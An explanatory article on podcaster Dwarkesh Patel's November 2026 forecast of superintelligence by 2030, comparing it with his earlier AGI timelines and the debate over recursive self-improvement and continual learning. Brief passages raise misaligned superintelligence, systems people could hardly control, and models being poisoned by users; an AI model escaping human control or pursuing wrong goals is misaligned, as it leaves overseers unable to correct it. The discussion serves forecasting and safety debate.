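# Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 forecast of superintelligence by 2030

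## What Patel forecast in November 2026

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) forecast in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* that artificial intelligence will match or surpass the best human experts in every field by 2030. He published the essay on 13 November 2026, with a 44-minute narration and the subtitle "Why I now expect superintelligence by 2030". Superintelligence is a loose term for AI that outperforms people in all areas. Patel writes that earlier in 2026 he would probably have put it "at least the better part of a decade" away.

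Patel, who is 26, started the Dwarkesh Podcast in 2020 while studying computer science at the University of Texas at Austin. It consists mostly of long, technical interviews. His guests have included AI researchers such as Ilya Sutskever and Andrej Karpathy, and company heads such as Mark Zuckerberg and Satya Nadella. TIME's *Dwarkesh Patel* (2024), his entry in the magazine's list of the hundred most influential people in AI, calls the show vital listening for people who work on the technology. He does not build frontier models himself, but he has access to the people who do and a record of arguing with them.

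In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), a video reply to critics released on 24 November, Patel describes himself as one of the main people who had spent a year and a half arguing that current models lack basic learning abilities and are less useful at work as a result. People therefore noticed when he shortened his timeline. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, a newsletter post on that month's changes of mind, Mowshowitz (2026) gave Patel's change its own section, next to those of full-time forecasters and safety researchers.

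### The two claims

Patel forecasts that AIs "as good as the best humans at AI research" are a couple of years away, and possibly only a couple of months. He claims that automating AI research will compress a great deal of progress into a single year, and that AIs "at least as good as the best human experts in every field" will exist soon afterwards, by 2030 and plausibly as early as 2027. He calls this "a wild claim" and adds that he did not believe it himself a couple of months earlier.

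Recursive self-improvement links the two. AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, which then do the next round of research. Human researchers already use AI to build AI, so the process has no clear starting date. Mowshowitz still finds it useful to speak of a point when it has begun in earnest, with humans less and less involved and each advance bringing the next one sooner. Many people in AI expect rapid progress from there. The blogger Noah Smith, introducing Naam's sceptical guest essay on his site, *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), described a widespread belief in a "fast takeoff", in which AI's abilities climb steeply once it gets good at improving itself.

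In his reply of 24 November, Patel imagines the compressed year containing as much progress as separates GPT-3 from GPT-6, two OpenAI language models about six years apart. The year would start with a system like GPT-7 or GPT-8. By the end of it, Patel says, AI systems would be capable in the general way that humans are and "on track to then rapidly become better than humans at everything". Superintelligence would therefore come some time after the compressed year, a little later than a quick reading of the essay suggests.

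Patel's dates are consistent but leave little slack. At the slow end of his range, the automated AI researcher arrives a couple of years after November 2026, in late 2028, and the compressed year could end by late 2029. Superintelligence would then arrive by 2030 only if that year starts promptly and delivers what he expects. At the fast end, an automated AI researcher in early 2027 would produce superintelligence within 2027 only if the compression took less than twelve months.

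Patel says he changed his mind in the three months before the essay. He credits debates about the question, on and off the podcast, and watching AI advance in fields where a computer can check the answer. Some of these debates are public. In September he released *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement* (2026), with John Schulman, Beren Millidge and Charlie O'Neill. Six days later he released *Noam Brown* (2026), an interview partly about what the surge of AI results in mathematics implies for automating AI research.

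Patel forecasts that AI will first master the narrow job of improving AI, and that broader abilities will follow from that. He changed his mind without concluding that AI had become a good employee. In the November reply, he still rates current AIs as worse than humans at almost everything. He says GPT-6 can solve some of the most famous open problems in mathematics but cannot be his video editor.

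Max Farrens, Gabe Fried and Thomas Larsen worked with Patel on significant parts of the research and writing. Farrens is the podcast's general manager, and in the November reply he reads the critics' objections aloud for Patel to answer. Larsen and four others wrote *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a detailed scenario of the arrival of superhuman AI. When they published it, they thought 2027 was the single most likely year for artificial general intelligence. Patel therefore worked out his new view with help from someone who had held short timelines well before he did. This doesn't count against the view, but it does mean that Patel and the *AI 2027* group are not fully independent sources.

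### What counts as superintelligence

Forecasters use several thresholds for advanced AI, so a forecast date has to be read with its threshold. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is the most familiar threshold and probably the vaguest. In a December 2025 essay, Patel used the term for AI that could completely automate about 95% of knowledge-work jobs. His superintelligence goes beyond ordinary office work, since it requires AI to match the best chemist, the best trial lawyer and the best novelist. His older AGI dates therefore refer to a different and easier milestone.

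Three days before Patel's essay, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) published *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, which gives new forecasts for two milestones similar to his. They work at the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind *AI 2027*. Their Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) milestone is roughly the point at which a company would rather rely only on automated researchers than have the best human team in the world with no AI. This test compares whole workforces, so speed and numbers can help an AI pass it, whereas Patel's phrase "as good as the best humans" is about quality. A company could plausibly reach one milestone some months before the other.

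Their later milestone is Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI), which is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks. They also describe it as AI that can automate all white-collar work. Patel's phrase requires AI only to match the experts, but in every field, and it doesn't limit those fields to desk work. The difference is small enough that the economist Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, treats a forecast of TED-AI as a forecast of superintelligence, and readers can take Patel's term in the same sense for most purposes.

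Other people define superintelligence more loosely or more strictly than Patel does. Mowshowitz includes an AI that can fully automate AI research, which Patel considers only the stage before superintelligence. Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and helped to invent the standard method of training AI on human feedback, has a stricter definition. In Patel's interview *Paul Christiano* (2026), he described systems "much better than humans at almost everything", which people would have very little chance of competing with or controlling. Patel's definition doesn't involve control, so an AI that equalled the best expert in each field would meet it even if people could still switch it off.

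### What the forecast leaves open

The word "expect" in Patel's subtitle could mean that 2030 is his median, the date by which he thinks superintelligence is as likely as not to have arrived. He would then be leaving about even odds that it comes later, possibly much later. If he instead means that he is confident it will arrive by 2030, his median must be earlier, perhaps in 2028 or 2029. His phrasing suggests confidence, since he writes that "we'll have" such AIs by 2030 and offers 2027 as the early possibility, which makes 2030 look like the late end of a range. But this inference rests only on his wording, which is a thin basis for scoring him later. "By 2030" could also mean by the start or by the end of that year, a large difference in a forecast that reaches only three or four years ahead.

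Patel gives no probability in the sentences where he states the two claims, or in the restatement that opens his reply on 24 November. He has put numbers on forecasts before, and the show notes to his July 2025 appearance on the Limitless Podcast give a 60% chance of AGI by 2040. When Patel asked Christiano about the present, Christiano gave about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year. Without a number, Patel's "expect" is harder to check than either of these forecasts and harder to compare with other people's.

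Those sentences also lack a condition that other forecasters make explicit. Lifland and colleagues expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 "assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown", and Christiano told Patel that his one in three was for the current trajectory "if we do not slow". AI companies or governments might agree to hold back the most advanced systems, which, as Mowshowitz points out, would lengthen timelines. When Patel writes that we are a couple of years "away", he seems to assume that work continues on its present course, so the charitable reading is that his forecast is conditional too. Without the condition, his claim would be considerably bolder, because he would also be making a political prediction that nobody manages to slow the work down before 2030.

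An AI company could have a superintelligent model in its own data centres for months before anyone outside used it. In Dwarkesh Podcast's *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models* (2026), an essay released on 2 December, Patel argues that the gap between the best internal models and the best public ones will grow by default. His forecast is about when superintelligent AIs exist, so it could come true somewhat before the public could confirm it.

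### The argument in four steps

Patel's argument depends on which kinds of work a computer can check, a distinction that comes from how developers train language models. In pretraining, the first and broadest stage, a model repeatedly predicts the next word fragment in an enormous body of writing, and an algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the correct prediction more likely. Researchers call the average error the loss and measure it on text held back from training.

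Reinforcement learning on verifiable rewards comes later. The model attempts tasks whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics problems with known solutions or code that must pass tests, and the algorithm makes whatever led to success more likely next time. Because no human has to grade the attempts, the model can practise on a vast scale. The method works directly only on such tasks. A program cannot check essays, business decisions or video edits in this way, and AI has improved more slowly at that kind of work.

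From there the argument runs as follows.

1. AI already speeds up AI research. Patel opens with this because he regards it as the less speculative part. His main exhibit is a report by METR, an independent evaluation organisation whose staff spent three months inside the AI company Anthropic.
2. Mathematics shows how fast a checkable field can fall. By Patel's account models could not reliably add four-digit numbers in 2023, and in the autumn of 2026 one of them solved a Millennium Prize problem, among the most famous in the subject, in 88 hours.
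3. AI research is checkable enough for something similar to happen there. AI companies care mainly about whether a new training recipe works, and they can measure that. Patel relies on what he calls verifiable proxies, scores a computer can calculate that stand in for general ability. The loss on held-back text is one. The speed at which an AI masters a video game it has never seen is another.
4. Automated research then compresses years of progress into one, and the progress is general. AI becomes better at law, medicine and management as well as at AI research.

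The first three steps concern when AI will match the best AI researchers. Only the fourth extends the argument to every other field, and someone could reject it while accepting the rest. Tadepalli reports that people with long timelines usually dispute this step. They think an AI that is superhuman at AI research would still lack data from other domains and could not collect it merely by thinking faster. He adds that evidence of faster research at Anthropic, however strong, does not help settle this dispute.

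Patel answers that learning algorithms are general even when their inventors had a narrow purpose. Researchers designed the transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, to outperform the best existing translation systems, and it turned out to be good at predicting all kinds of text and at generating images. Reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, first solved high-school mathematics and simple coding problems and are now useful well beyond both. If an automated AI researcher's discoveries carry over in the same way, a narrow advance in AI research becomes a broad one. But they might carry over only to other work whose results can be checked, in which case Patel could be right about the automated researcher and still be wrong about superintelligence by 2030.

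## His earlier forecasts, 2023 to mid-2026

Patel had published forecasts with dates for almost three years before he changed his mind, and the milestone he was forecasting changed nearly as often as the date. Some of his forecasts are for AGI, some are for particular skills such as doing a company's taxes, and hardly any are for superintelligence. How far he moved in November 2026 therefore depends a good deal on which earlier forecast is used for comparison.

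### Seventy per cent by 2040

On 26 December 2023, Patel published *Will scaling work?*, a debate between two invented characters, a Believer and a Skeptic. Scaling means improving AI by training larger models on more data with more computing power ("compute").

The Skeptic's main worry is data. By his estimate, developers would need about 10^35 arithmetic operations to train an AI that could reliably write a scientific paper, and about 100,000 times more text than they seemed to have. Developers could close that gap only if models learned from material the models themselves generated. The Believer answers that this kind of learning gets easier as models improve. Once a model solves a hard problem one time in a hundred, developers can reward the successful attempt, which raises the model's success rate.

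In his own voice, Patel gave a 70% chance that scaling, with better algorithms and hardware, would produce AGI by 2040. He used AGI to mean roughly AI that can automate most cognitive labour and speed up further AI progress. He gave the other 30% to the Skeptic being right and language models being a dead end. These numbers leave no chance that scaling produces AGI after 2040, so they are best read as a rough statement of confidence. He also guessed that his timeline would be shorter if he knew what the AI companies were keeping secret.

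The Believer also describes recursive self-improvement. Millions of copies of a future GPT-8 write faster code and find better training settings, which makes GPT-9 cheaper to build, and so on. So Patel clearly knew the idea well three years before he predicted it would happen soon.

### Two even-odds bets

By mid-2025 the Believer had proved largely right about rewarding successful attempts, as companies had used that method to train reasoning models on mathematics and code. These models impressed Patel, but he had also spent around a hundred hours trying to build AI tools for his podcast, which made his timelines longer.

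In *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner* (Dwarkesh Podcast, 2025), Patel named two milestones and the years for which he would take an even bet. His blog's index, *Essays*, dates the piece 2 June 2025.

He chose 2028 as the date for an AI that could do his small business's taxes from start to finish, as well as a competent general manager could in a week. The AI would have to find receipts on different websites, email people for missing invoices, fill in the form and send it to the tax authority. Patel thought AI was about as good at using a computer as GPT-2 had been at language, and that doing taxes would be an advance comparable to GPT-4. OpenAI had taken four years to get from GPT-2 to GPT-4. Two Anthropic researchers, Sholto Douglas and Trenton Bricken, had told him they expected agents this reliable by the end of 2026, and he said he would bet against that.

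He chose 2032 for an AI that learns on the job as easily and quickly as a human, in any white-collar work. His example was an AI video editor that, after six months, understands his preferences and audience as well as a human editor would. Patel considered this the big missing ability, because without it users are stuck with whatever a model can do when they first open it. He saw no obvious way to add it, but seven years seemed a long time to him, since GPT-1 had only just come out seven years earlier.

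The 2032 bet is the closest he came in 2025 to forecasting superintelligence. He argued that copies of a model with this ability could learn every job in the economy at once and pool what they learned, so it might become superintelligent quite quickly without better algorithms. He also called his probability distributions "super wide" and wrote that a superintelligence with the wrong goals in 2028 was "a totally plausible outcome".

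Some people known for short timelines had views close to Patel's. Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of *AI 2027*, commented on the Dwarkesh Podcast site that he and Patel seriously disagreed only about learning on the job, which he gave AI even odds of achieving by the end of 2028. He expected AI to start speeding up research on algorithms around then, so that discoveries that feel like they belong to 2032 would arrive later the same year. Patel's November 2026 argument relies on much the same mechanism. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, commented that his own median for "things going crazy" was roughly 2032. He thought companies would probably fully automate AI research before any AI matched the best humans at learning on the job.

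### This decade or much later

Patel wrote that "AGI timelines are very lognormal". A waiting time is lognormal when its logarithm follows a bell curve. The chance per year rises to an early peak and then declines slowly, so the most likely year comes well before the median. If *m* is the median wait and σ measures the forecast's spread, the peak comes at *m* divided by e to the power σ². With a median wait of seven years from June 2025 and σ equal to 1 (chosen for illustration), the peak comes after about 2.6 years, in early 2028, while the median is 2032.

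He expected this shape because training compute could not keep growing at its recent pace. The compute used to train the most advanced models had grown more than fourfold a year. Five more years at that pace would multiply it by about 1,000, and ten by about a million. There are not enough advanced chips or power stations for that, and at some point training would take up too much of the economy's output. In July 2025 he told the Limitless Podcast that these limits would slow the growth by 2028, or 2030 at the latest.

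A figure from his 2023 essay implies a similar date. The Believer estimates that companies could train a model with 10,000 times GPT-4's compute before spending 1% of world output on it. If compute grew fourfold a year, they would reach that level in about six and a half years, near the end of 2029.

After that, Patel argued, progress would have to come mostly from better algorithms, and researchers would already have found the easy ones. He therefore expected the yearly chance of AGI to be highest in the 2020s and to fall sharply afterwards. If AGI hadn't arrived by 2030, the world might stay fairly normal into the 2030s or even the 2040s.

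The word "lognormal" is loose, since nothing about chip supply favours that curve over any other with an early peak and a long tail. The basic point, that the next few years are unusually important when a fast-growing input must soon slow down, seems right to both methodical and casual forecasters. But Patel also assumed that algorithmic progress would get harder roughly as it does for human researchers. If AI does the research, the supply of researchers can also grow quickly, and better algorithms could arrive faster just as the growth of compute slows. Patel came to expect roughly this in 2026.

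### Sixty per cent by 2040

In the Limitless interview of 14 July 2025, the hosts asked Patel to explain the 60% chance of AGI by 2040 that he had given a little earlier in his book *The Scaling Era*. He said he had thought about which abilities AI still lacked and what stood in the way, and had added a general intuition that things take longer than people expect.

In the same conversation he called AGI likely within the next decade and put his own timeline slightly later than 2032. He suggested a working definition of AGI as AI that can do perhaps 90% of what people do at a desk. These statements are barely consistent. If he gave a 50% chance by about 2033 and 60% by 2040, he assigned only ten percentage points to those seven years, or about one and a half points a year, compared with an average of about six points a year before 2033. This steep drop is consistent with his claim about the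 years after 2030.

His probability for 2040 had apparently fallen from 70% to 60% since 2023, even though developers had made progress on the data problem that worried the Skeptic. This may be partly because his idea of AGI had become stricter. He told the hosts that it makes sense to move the goalposts when models pass the old tests but still can't do most jobs.

### December 2025

In *Dwarkesh Patel's thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, dated 2 December, Patel (2025) described himself as moderately bearish in the short term and "explosively bullish" in the long term. He expected AGI "in the next decade or two", and now set the threshold for AGI at 95% of knowledge-work jobs. He thought AI companies would probably release a first version of continual learning in 2026, and that the human-level version might take another five to ten years. This would put the human-level version at about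 2031 to 2036, close to his June bet or somewhat later.

He also expected that in 2030 companies would have made significant progress on continual learning and would be starting to earn hundreds of billions of dollars from their models. The models would not have automated all knowledge work, and he would be saying that AGI still needed a few more things.

He treated revenue as an important measure of AI capability. Knowledge workers earn tens of trillions of dollars a year, and he put AI companies' revenue about four orders of magnitude below the trillions that he thought customers would pay for real AGI. He took this gap as evidence that models were much less capable than they looked. He said models were becoming more impressive as fast as people with short timelines predicted, but more useful only as fast as people with long timelines predicted.

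### When the view began to move

In early August 2026 Patel published a piece on the rising price of compute. In one of its scenarios, according to the Chinese technology outlet 新智元's *最大AI黑洞！Anthropic年入1万亿美元后，算力价格狂飙10倍* (2026), Anthropic earns $1 trillion a year by the end of 2027 and compute prices are ten times higher. 张 explains the arithmetic behind the scenario in *知名科技博主Dwarkesh Patel：AI模型越智能、算力越值钱，普通用户将被“价格挤出”*, a summary for the financial news site Wallstreetcn. Revenue at the leading companies was growing about tenfold a year and the industry's compute only about threefold, so the companies' revenue per unit of compute would have to more than triple each year.

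This was a thought experiment about prices and gave no date for AGI, but it is hard to reconcile with his picture of 2030. Eight months earlier, he had expected hundreds of billions of dollars in revenue by the end of the decade and had treated trillions as a sign of AGI. Now he was considering a case where a single company earned a trillion within seventeen months. Revenue had become a less reliable sign of AGI, though, because scarcity was also pushing it up. By his figures, Anthropic's margin on running models for customers had risen from 40% in mid-2025 to more than 80%.

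The language of his episode notes changed in the same month. On 25 August, Patel (2026) wrote in *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world’s compute by 2028* that companies would shift compute from serving customers to training "as RSI [recursive self-improvement] draws near". Later in the notes, he wrote that RSI and continual learning would "eventually" centralise the industry further. In the notes to his September interview with Noam Brown, he asked how anyone would know that models were aligned "before we kick off RSI".

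These dates match what he later remembered. Patel says he changed his mind over three months, which began in mid-August. He probably did not reach the new view before mid-September, since he had not believed it even a couple of months before the essay. Mowshowitz thought that many people who shortened their timelines that November were late, and a lot of these updates felt to him like "people fixing their failure to update previously".

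### How large the shift is

| Date | Milestone | Year or probability | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 December 2023 | AGI: automates most cognitive labour | 70% by 2040 | Patel, *Will scaling work?* |
| 2 June 2025 | AI does a small business's taxes end to end | 50% by 2028 | Dwarkesh Podcast |
| 2 June 2025 | AI learns on the job as well as a human in any white-collar work | 50% by 2032 | Dwarkesh Podcast |
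| 2 June 2025 | Misaligned superintelligence | "Totally plausible" in 2028 | Dwarkesh Podcast |
| 14 July 2025 | AGI: about 90% of desk work | 60% by 2040; "likely" within a decade | Limitless Podcast |
| 2 December 2025 | AGI: automates 95% of knowledge-work jobs | "In the next decade or two" | Patel, December 2025 essay |
| 2 December 2025 | Human-level continual learning | About 2031 to 2036 | Patel, December 2025 essay |
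| 2 December 2025 | AI companies earn hundreds of billions of dollars, without AGI | By 2030 | Patel, December 2025 essay |
| Earlier in 2026, as recalled in November | Superintelligence | At least the better part of a decade away | Patel, November 2026 essay |

The thirteen years between 2040 and 2027 are a poor measure of how much Patel's forecast changed. He thought AGI was more likely than not by 2040, while 2027 is the earliest date he now finds plausible for superintelligence, which is a different milestone.

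His own recollection is a better basis for comparison, because both the old and new forecasts are then about superintelligence. "The better part of a decade" is vague, but six to nine years from early 2026 gives 2032 to 2035. If 2030 is his new median, he moved his forecast two to five years earlier. If 2030 is the late end of his range and his median is 2028 or 2029, the shift is three to seven years. Since he said "at least", the shift could be larger in either case.

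Measured against the 2032 bet, the shift is similar at the low end. An AI that equals the best experts in every field would presumably have to learn as well as they do, so the new forecast implies human-level learning by 2030, two years or more ahead of the old median. The shift looks bigger for AGI, at five to ten years. Someone who expects AGI in a decade or two might have a median anywhere from the mid-2030s to about 2040, while the new forecast implies AGI by 2030 at the latest, because it requires AGI before superintelligence.

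Measuring the change in years probably exaggerates it, though, because of the shape of his earlier forecast. Suppose someone gives AGI a 42% chance by the end of 2030 and adds only two points a year after that. The median is then the end of 2034. Raising the chance by 2030 by just eight points, to 50%, would move the median four years earlier.

Probabilities are steadier, but Patel never gave one for 2030, so any figure has to be reconstructed. A lognormal forecast made in June 2025 with a median of 2032 gives a probability of about 32% before the end of 2030 if σ is 0.5, and about 41% if σ is 1. His December statements suggest a lower figure, about 19% with a median of 2038 and a σ of 1. So he may have gone from about 20–40% to well over half. If "expect" now means about 75%, his probability has grown two to four times. This is a big update for three months, although he had taken the possibility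 seriously all along.

### What he can no longer hold

Some of Patel's December forecasts are technically consistent with his new one. The year 2030 falls within "the next decade or two", and he said only that human-level continual learning *may* take five to ten more years. But in December he expected to be saying in 2030 that AGI had not arrived, while he now expects AI to match the best experts in every field by then. A superintelligence might exist in 2030 without having automated every office, but Patel would have trouble using this to reconcile the two forecasts. In December he dismissed explanations based on slow adoption as "cope" for missing abilities, and argued that companies would take on real AGI more easily than they hire people.

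Patel reversed himself most sharply on automated AI researchers. People with short timelines had told him that companies would first build a superhuman AI researcher, and that a million copies of it would then work out how to make AI learn from experience. Patel compared this to the joke about losing money on every sale and making it up in volume. He found it "super implausible" that a system without a child's basic learning abilities would solve a problem that humans had failed to solve for most of a century. In November 2026 he expected the automated researcher to come first and the general abilities to follow, though he still thought current models lacked those basic learning abilities.

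## Learning on the job, the bottleneck behind his longer timelines

Researchers call the missing ability continual learning, which means lasting improvement from experience and feedback while working. Patel thought its absence explained why models that passed difficult exams still made poor employees. He cited this lack in June 2025 to argue that AI would not soon take over most office work, and in December to argue that AGI was not close.

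### What a model keeps and what it loses

A language model stores knowledge in its weights, the numbers that set how strongly each artificial neuron affects the others. Training changes the weights, but they stay fixed after release, and every user starts from the same copy. According to *Teaching AI to learn*, a January 2026 explainer from the AI news site Transformer, telling a chatbot that it has done well does not change its weights.

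A model can still learn during a conversation, because examples and corrections in its context window, the text it can take into account at one time, change what it writes next. Researchers call this in-context learning. The next session starts without that text and with the same weights as before. Some chatbots seem to remember their users because software saves facts from earlier chats in a database and puts them back into the context window when they look relevant.

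Developers can't simply train a model continuously, because new training tends to overwrite old knowledge. Researchers first saw this "catastrophic forgetting" in tiny networks more than 35 years ago, and there is some evidence that it is worse in larger language models. The brain gets round the problem by dividing the work between the hippocampus, which stores new memories quickly in fairly separate groups of neurons, and the neocortex, which changes slowly. Developers can reduce forgetting by mixing old training material in with the new, but each update then becomes a separate project.

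Safety is another reason to keep the weights fixed. If a model learned from every user, malicious users could teach it to be racist. The computer scientist Yejin Choi also pointed out at Davos in January 2026 that safety tests run before release might no longer apply to a model that kept changing. AI companies would have some reason not to let released models keep learning, even if they had solved forgetting.

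### Five out of ten

Patel ran into the problem in his own production work. He tried to get models to make automatic transcripts readable, pick out clips for social media and write essays with him one passage at a time. These are short, self-contained tasks with text as input and output, so they should suit a language model better than almost anything else. In his June essay on the Dwarkesh Podcast site, he rated the models "5/10" at them.

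The lack of improvement bothered Patel more than the score itself. He accepted that a model might start out better than the average person at many tasks. But he couldn't give it the general feedback he would give a person, and rewording its instructions produced nothing like the improvement he saw in his staff. His editors had become very good by noticing small things for themselves and thinking hard about what excited him and what worked for the audience. He considered this ability to learn, rather than raw intelligence, the main reason people are useful at work.

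When Patel wrote essays with a model, its suggestions for the first four paragraphs or so were bad. After he rewrote a paragraph himself and showed the model what he had wanted, its next suggestions could be good. When the session ended, the model lost everything it had learned about his style.

He compared this to teaching the saxophone to a line of students who get one attempt each. As soon as a student makes a mistake, the teacher sends her away and writes instructions for the next one, who has to play Charlie Parker from those instructions alone. No instructions would be good enough, because people learn the saxophone by blowing into it, listening and adjusting. Patel thought users of language models could only write instructions of this kind.

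Mowshowitz (2025) replied in *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning* that much of this was a "Skill Issue". If a few rewritten paragraphs were enough to make the model helpful, Patel could save a collection of them and load it at the start of each session. Mowshowitz also thought the saxophone comparison understated what users can do, because they can supply hundreds of thousands of words of notes, build tools for the model, and send in the same student in the same mental state as many times as they like. He added that employers spend years training people, and hardly anyone had put that much effort into preparing a model for one job.

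Mowshowitz is probably right about the essays. Ryan Greenblatt, commenting on the June essay, likewise thought that simple fine-tuning (further training on a small set of examples) with a bit of reinforcement learning would fix the podcast tasks, and that nobody had yet turned this into an easy-to-use product. But better technique would reduce the problem without removing it, because a collection of examples contains only what Patel thought to include, and his editors were valuable partly because they noticed things he hadn't told them.

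### Longer memories and custom training

Coding agents already had a partial substitute for lasting memory. When a session in Anthropic's Claude Code gets long, the program compresses it into a written summary and continues from that. Patel expected this to work badly outside software, where much of what people know never gets written down. Even in software, Claude Code would sometimes undo an improvement that he and the model had worked hard to find, because the summary had left out the reason for it. Mowshowitz suggested putting the reason in a code comment, which is sensible for software, but an editor has no obvious equivalent place to record a feel for an audience.

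The alternative is to keep the whole history in the context window. By January 2026 several companies offered windows of one to two million tokens (word fragments), the larger of which holds about 25 novels. In a July 2025 interview, according to a digest of the tech show TBPN, Patel argued that reaching a billion tokens would be infeasible without a new architecture. Transformers relate each token to the ones before it through an operation called attention, and the computation required grows with the square of the text's length. A billion tokens is 500 times two million, so attention over the whole text would take about 250,000 times as many operations.

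A reader who had worked on long contexts for almost three years defended this route in the comments on the Dwarkesh Podcast site, arguing that a person's whole career is just one very long session. The reader estimated that a software engineer's career would fill about a trillion tokens, but admitted that there was a worse obstacle than cost. The first few examples in a context help a model a lot, but the benefit soon levels off. If that is right, even a cheap billion-token window would not produce a model that keeps improving for months.

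Patel also considered custom training, in which a company would set up reinforcement learning on the tasks it cares about, with a practice environment and a way of scoring attempts. He objected that none of his editors had needed someone to build such an environment for each part of the job. Long tasks also slow the method, since a model may have to work for two hours before anyone can tell whether it succeeded. A smarter model might design its own exercises from general feedback, but Patel thought this sounded "really hard" and didn't know how widely it would work.

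In December he illustrated the point with a dinner conversation between an AI researcher and a biologist who had long timelines. When asked what AI would struggle with, the biologist described looking at slides and deciding whether a dot was a macrophage, a type of immune cell, or only looked like one. The AI researcher replied that image classification was a textbook problem and that a model for it would be easy to train.

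Patel thought the researcher had missed the point. Someone could train a classifier for the way this lab prepares its slides, but another lab prepares them differently, and the biologist would have some other small task to do next. People do perhaps a hundred things a day that require judgment and local knowledge, and these change from day to day. Human workers are valuable, he argued, because nobody has to build a training pipeline for each task.

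This is also why he disagreed with Trenton Bricken of Anthropic. Bricken had said on the podcast that even if AI progress stopped completely, companies would find it worthwhile to collect data on white-collar tasks one by one, and would automate them within five years. Patel thought less than 25% of white-collar employment would disappear under those conditions. He still paid a person to tidy his transcripts, although Claude 4 Opus could technically do it.

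The disagreement depends largely on what a training pipeline costs. Patel is right that building one isn't worthwhile for a single lab's slides if engineers must do it by hand, but the macrophage example is much weaker if a model can build pipelines cheaply. Greenblatt thought people learn on the job by something close to reinforcement learning, noticing when something went well or badly and adjusting. Models were worse than people at judging their own work and learned less from each attempt, but he regarded both as differences of degree, and both were shrinking.

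Greenblatt's own arithmetic suggests the remaining difference was large. A human brain performs roughly 3 × 10²³ operations in a lifetime, and AI companies would soon be training models with 10²⁷ operations, more than 3,000 lifetimes' worth. If models could learn as efficiently as the best humans while using as much computation as a brain, such a training run would almost immediately produce something vastly superhuman.

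### The argument from what AI companies buy

By December 2025 Patel was using his complaint about products to argue for longer timelines. AI companies were paying a supply chain of firms to build environments in which models practise particular skills, such as using a web browser or building financial models in Excel. Patel argued that this spending was pointless if models would soon learn on the job by themselves, and that AGI was not imminent if they wouldn't. He therefore thought it was inconsistent to expect AGI soon and be enthusiastic about this kind of training, as people with short timelines often were.

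Patel quoted the AI researcher Beren Millidge, who estimated that companies were spending billions of dollars on experts, including PhDs and doctors, to write questions and model answers. This reminded Millidge of expert systems, an older kind of AI in which people entered specialists' knowledge by hand, and it moved him slightly towards longer timelines. Patel thought robotics showed the same weakness. People can learn to operate existing robots by remote control with very little practice, so the hardware is good enough for useful work. But companies had to collect recordings in a thousand different homes to teach robots to pick up dishes and fold laundry.

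Patel himself raised an obvious reply. Even if every copy of a model could learn Excel at work, it would be more efficient to teach the skill once, before release. He accepted this for common tools such as browsers, but answered that most jobs depend heavily on skills specific to one company.

He conceded more than he seems to have noticed. If a company would teach common skills in advance even when it had a human-like learner, its spending on them isn't evidence of whether it expects to have one. Companies also need revenue now, so one that expected AGI in 2028 would still want to sell a model that was good at Excel in 2026.

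A reader on the Dwarkesh Podcast site suggested that practice in enough different environments might itself teach a model how to learn. In that case, the spending Patel took as a sign of failure would be the way to success. The reader proposed testing whether models trained in more environments pick up unfamiliar tasks faster after release, with no further training. Without results from such a test, the spending shows that models of the time didn't learn like people, which few doubted, but it is little help in predicting how soon they would.

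Patel also doubted that companies could close the gap just by doing more reinforcement learning. In pretraining, researchers had measured a smooth fall in loss over many orders of magnitude of compute. There was no comparable public trend for reinforcement learning on verifiable rewards, and he accused optimists of using pretraining's reputation to make the case for it. He cited the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord, who had pieced together an estimate from benchmark charts for OpenAI's o-series of reasoning models. Ord concluded that a gain as large as the step from one GPT generation to the next would take roughly a 1,000,000-fold increase in total reinforcement-learning compute.

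Total compute could not grow that much before the slowdown Patel expected by 2030. Spending on reinforcement learning had started from a low base, so it could grow faster than the total for a while, but not by a factor of a million. Ord's estimate is rough because he had only a few published charts, and they show what extra compute achieves with the methods of the time. The estimate is a good reason to doubt that scale alone would be enough, but it is little help in predicting what better methods might do.

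### Slow customers or missing abilities

Patel dismissed as "cope" another argument open to optimists, that the abilities were there and businesses were just slow to use them. He relied on a comparison from Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher. Skilled immigrants fit into the economy almost at once, and nobody has to redesign a company around them. An AI with human abilities should fit in even faster, since it could read all of a firm's messages and documents in minutes. Hiring a person is also risky because good and bad candidates are hard to tell apart, whereas a firm that had tested one copy of an AI could take on as many more as it liked.

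One of his readers thought he had overlooked the engineering needed to make models useful in a job. Claude was far more useful for programming in Claude Code than in a chat window, and Claude Code had taken serious effort to build. If no one had built it, Patel might have concluded that the models were useless for programming, and other professions might just lack a similar product. This is a good objection, and it means that low usage is a poor measure of ability. But the models of 2025 still weren't equal to human employees, who can start work without a special product.

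Mowshowitz kept to his earlier view in the weeks after the December essay. He agreed that models were becoming more impressive faster than they were becoming valuable to people, but blamed much of the gap on users' lack of skill and slowness to adjust. He didn't think a fully autonomous AI lawyer would need continual learning. He also thought Patel's own tasks were less typical than Patel supposed, since anyone would find it hard to predict which interview clip will do well.

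The December essay gives another explanation for why models have been less useful than expected, and it fits Patel's later forecast rather well. In office work, a few exceptional people produce much of the value, while all copies of a model are about equally able. People who compare models with the median worker therefore overestimate what the models are worth. When models reach the level of the best workers, their value could rise suddenly, because every copy gets there at once.

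### The "automated Ilya"

People with short timelines saw the million copies of an AI researcher as a way around all of this. Companies could build the researcher with their existing clumsy methods and have the copies solve continual learning. Patel called the researcher "automated Ilya", after Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI.

He found the plan "super implausible" mainly because the worker would lack the ability it had to invent. Adding copies of the worker would not help, which was the point of his joke about making up losses in volume.

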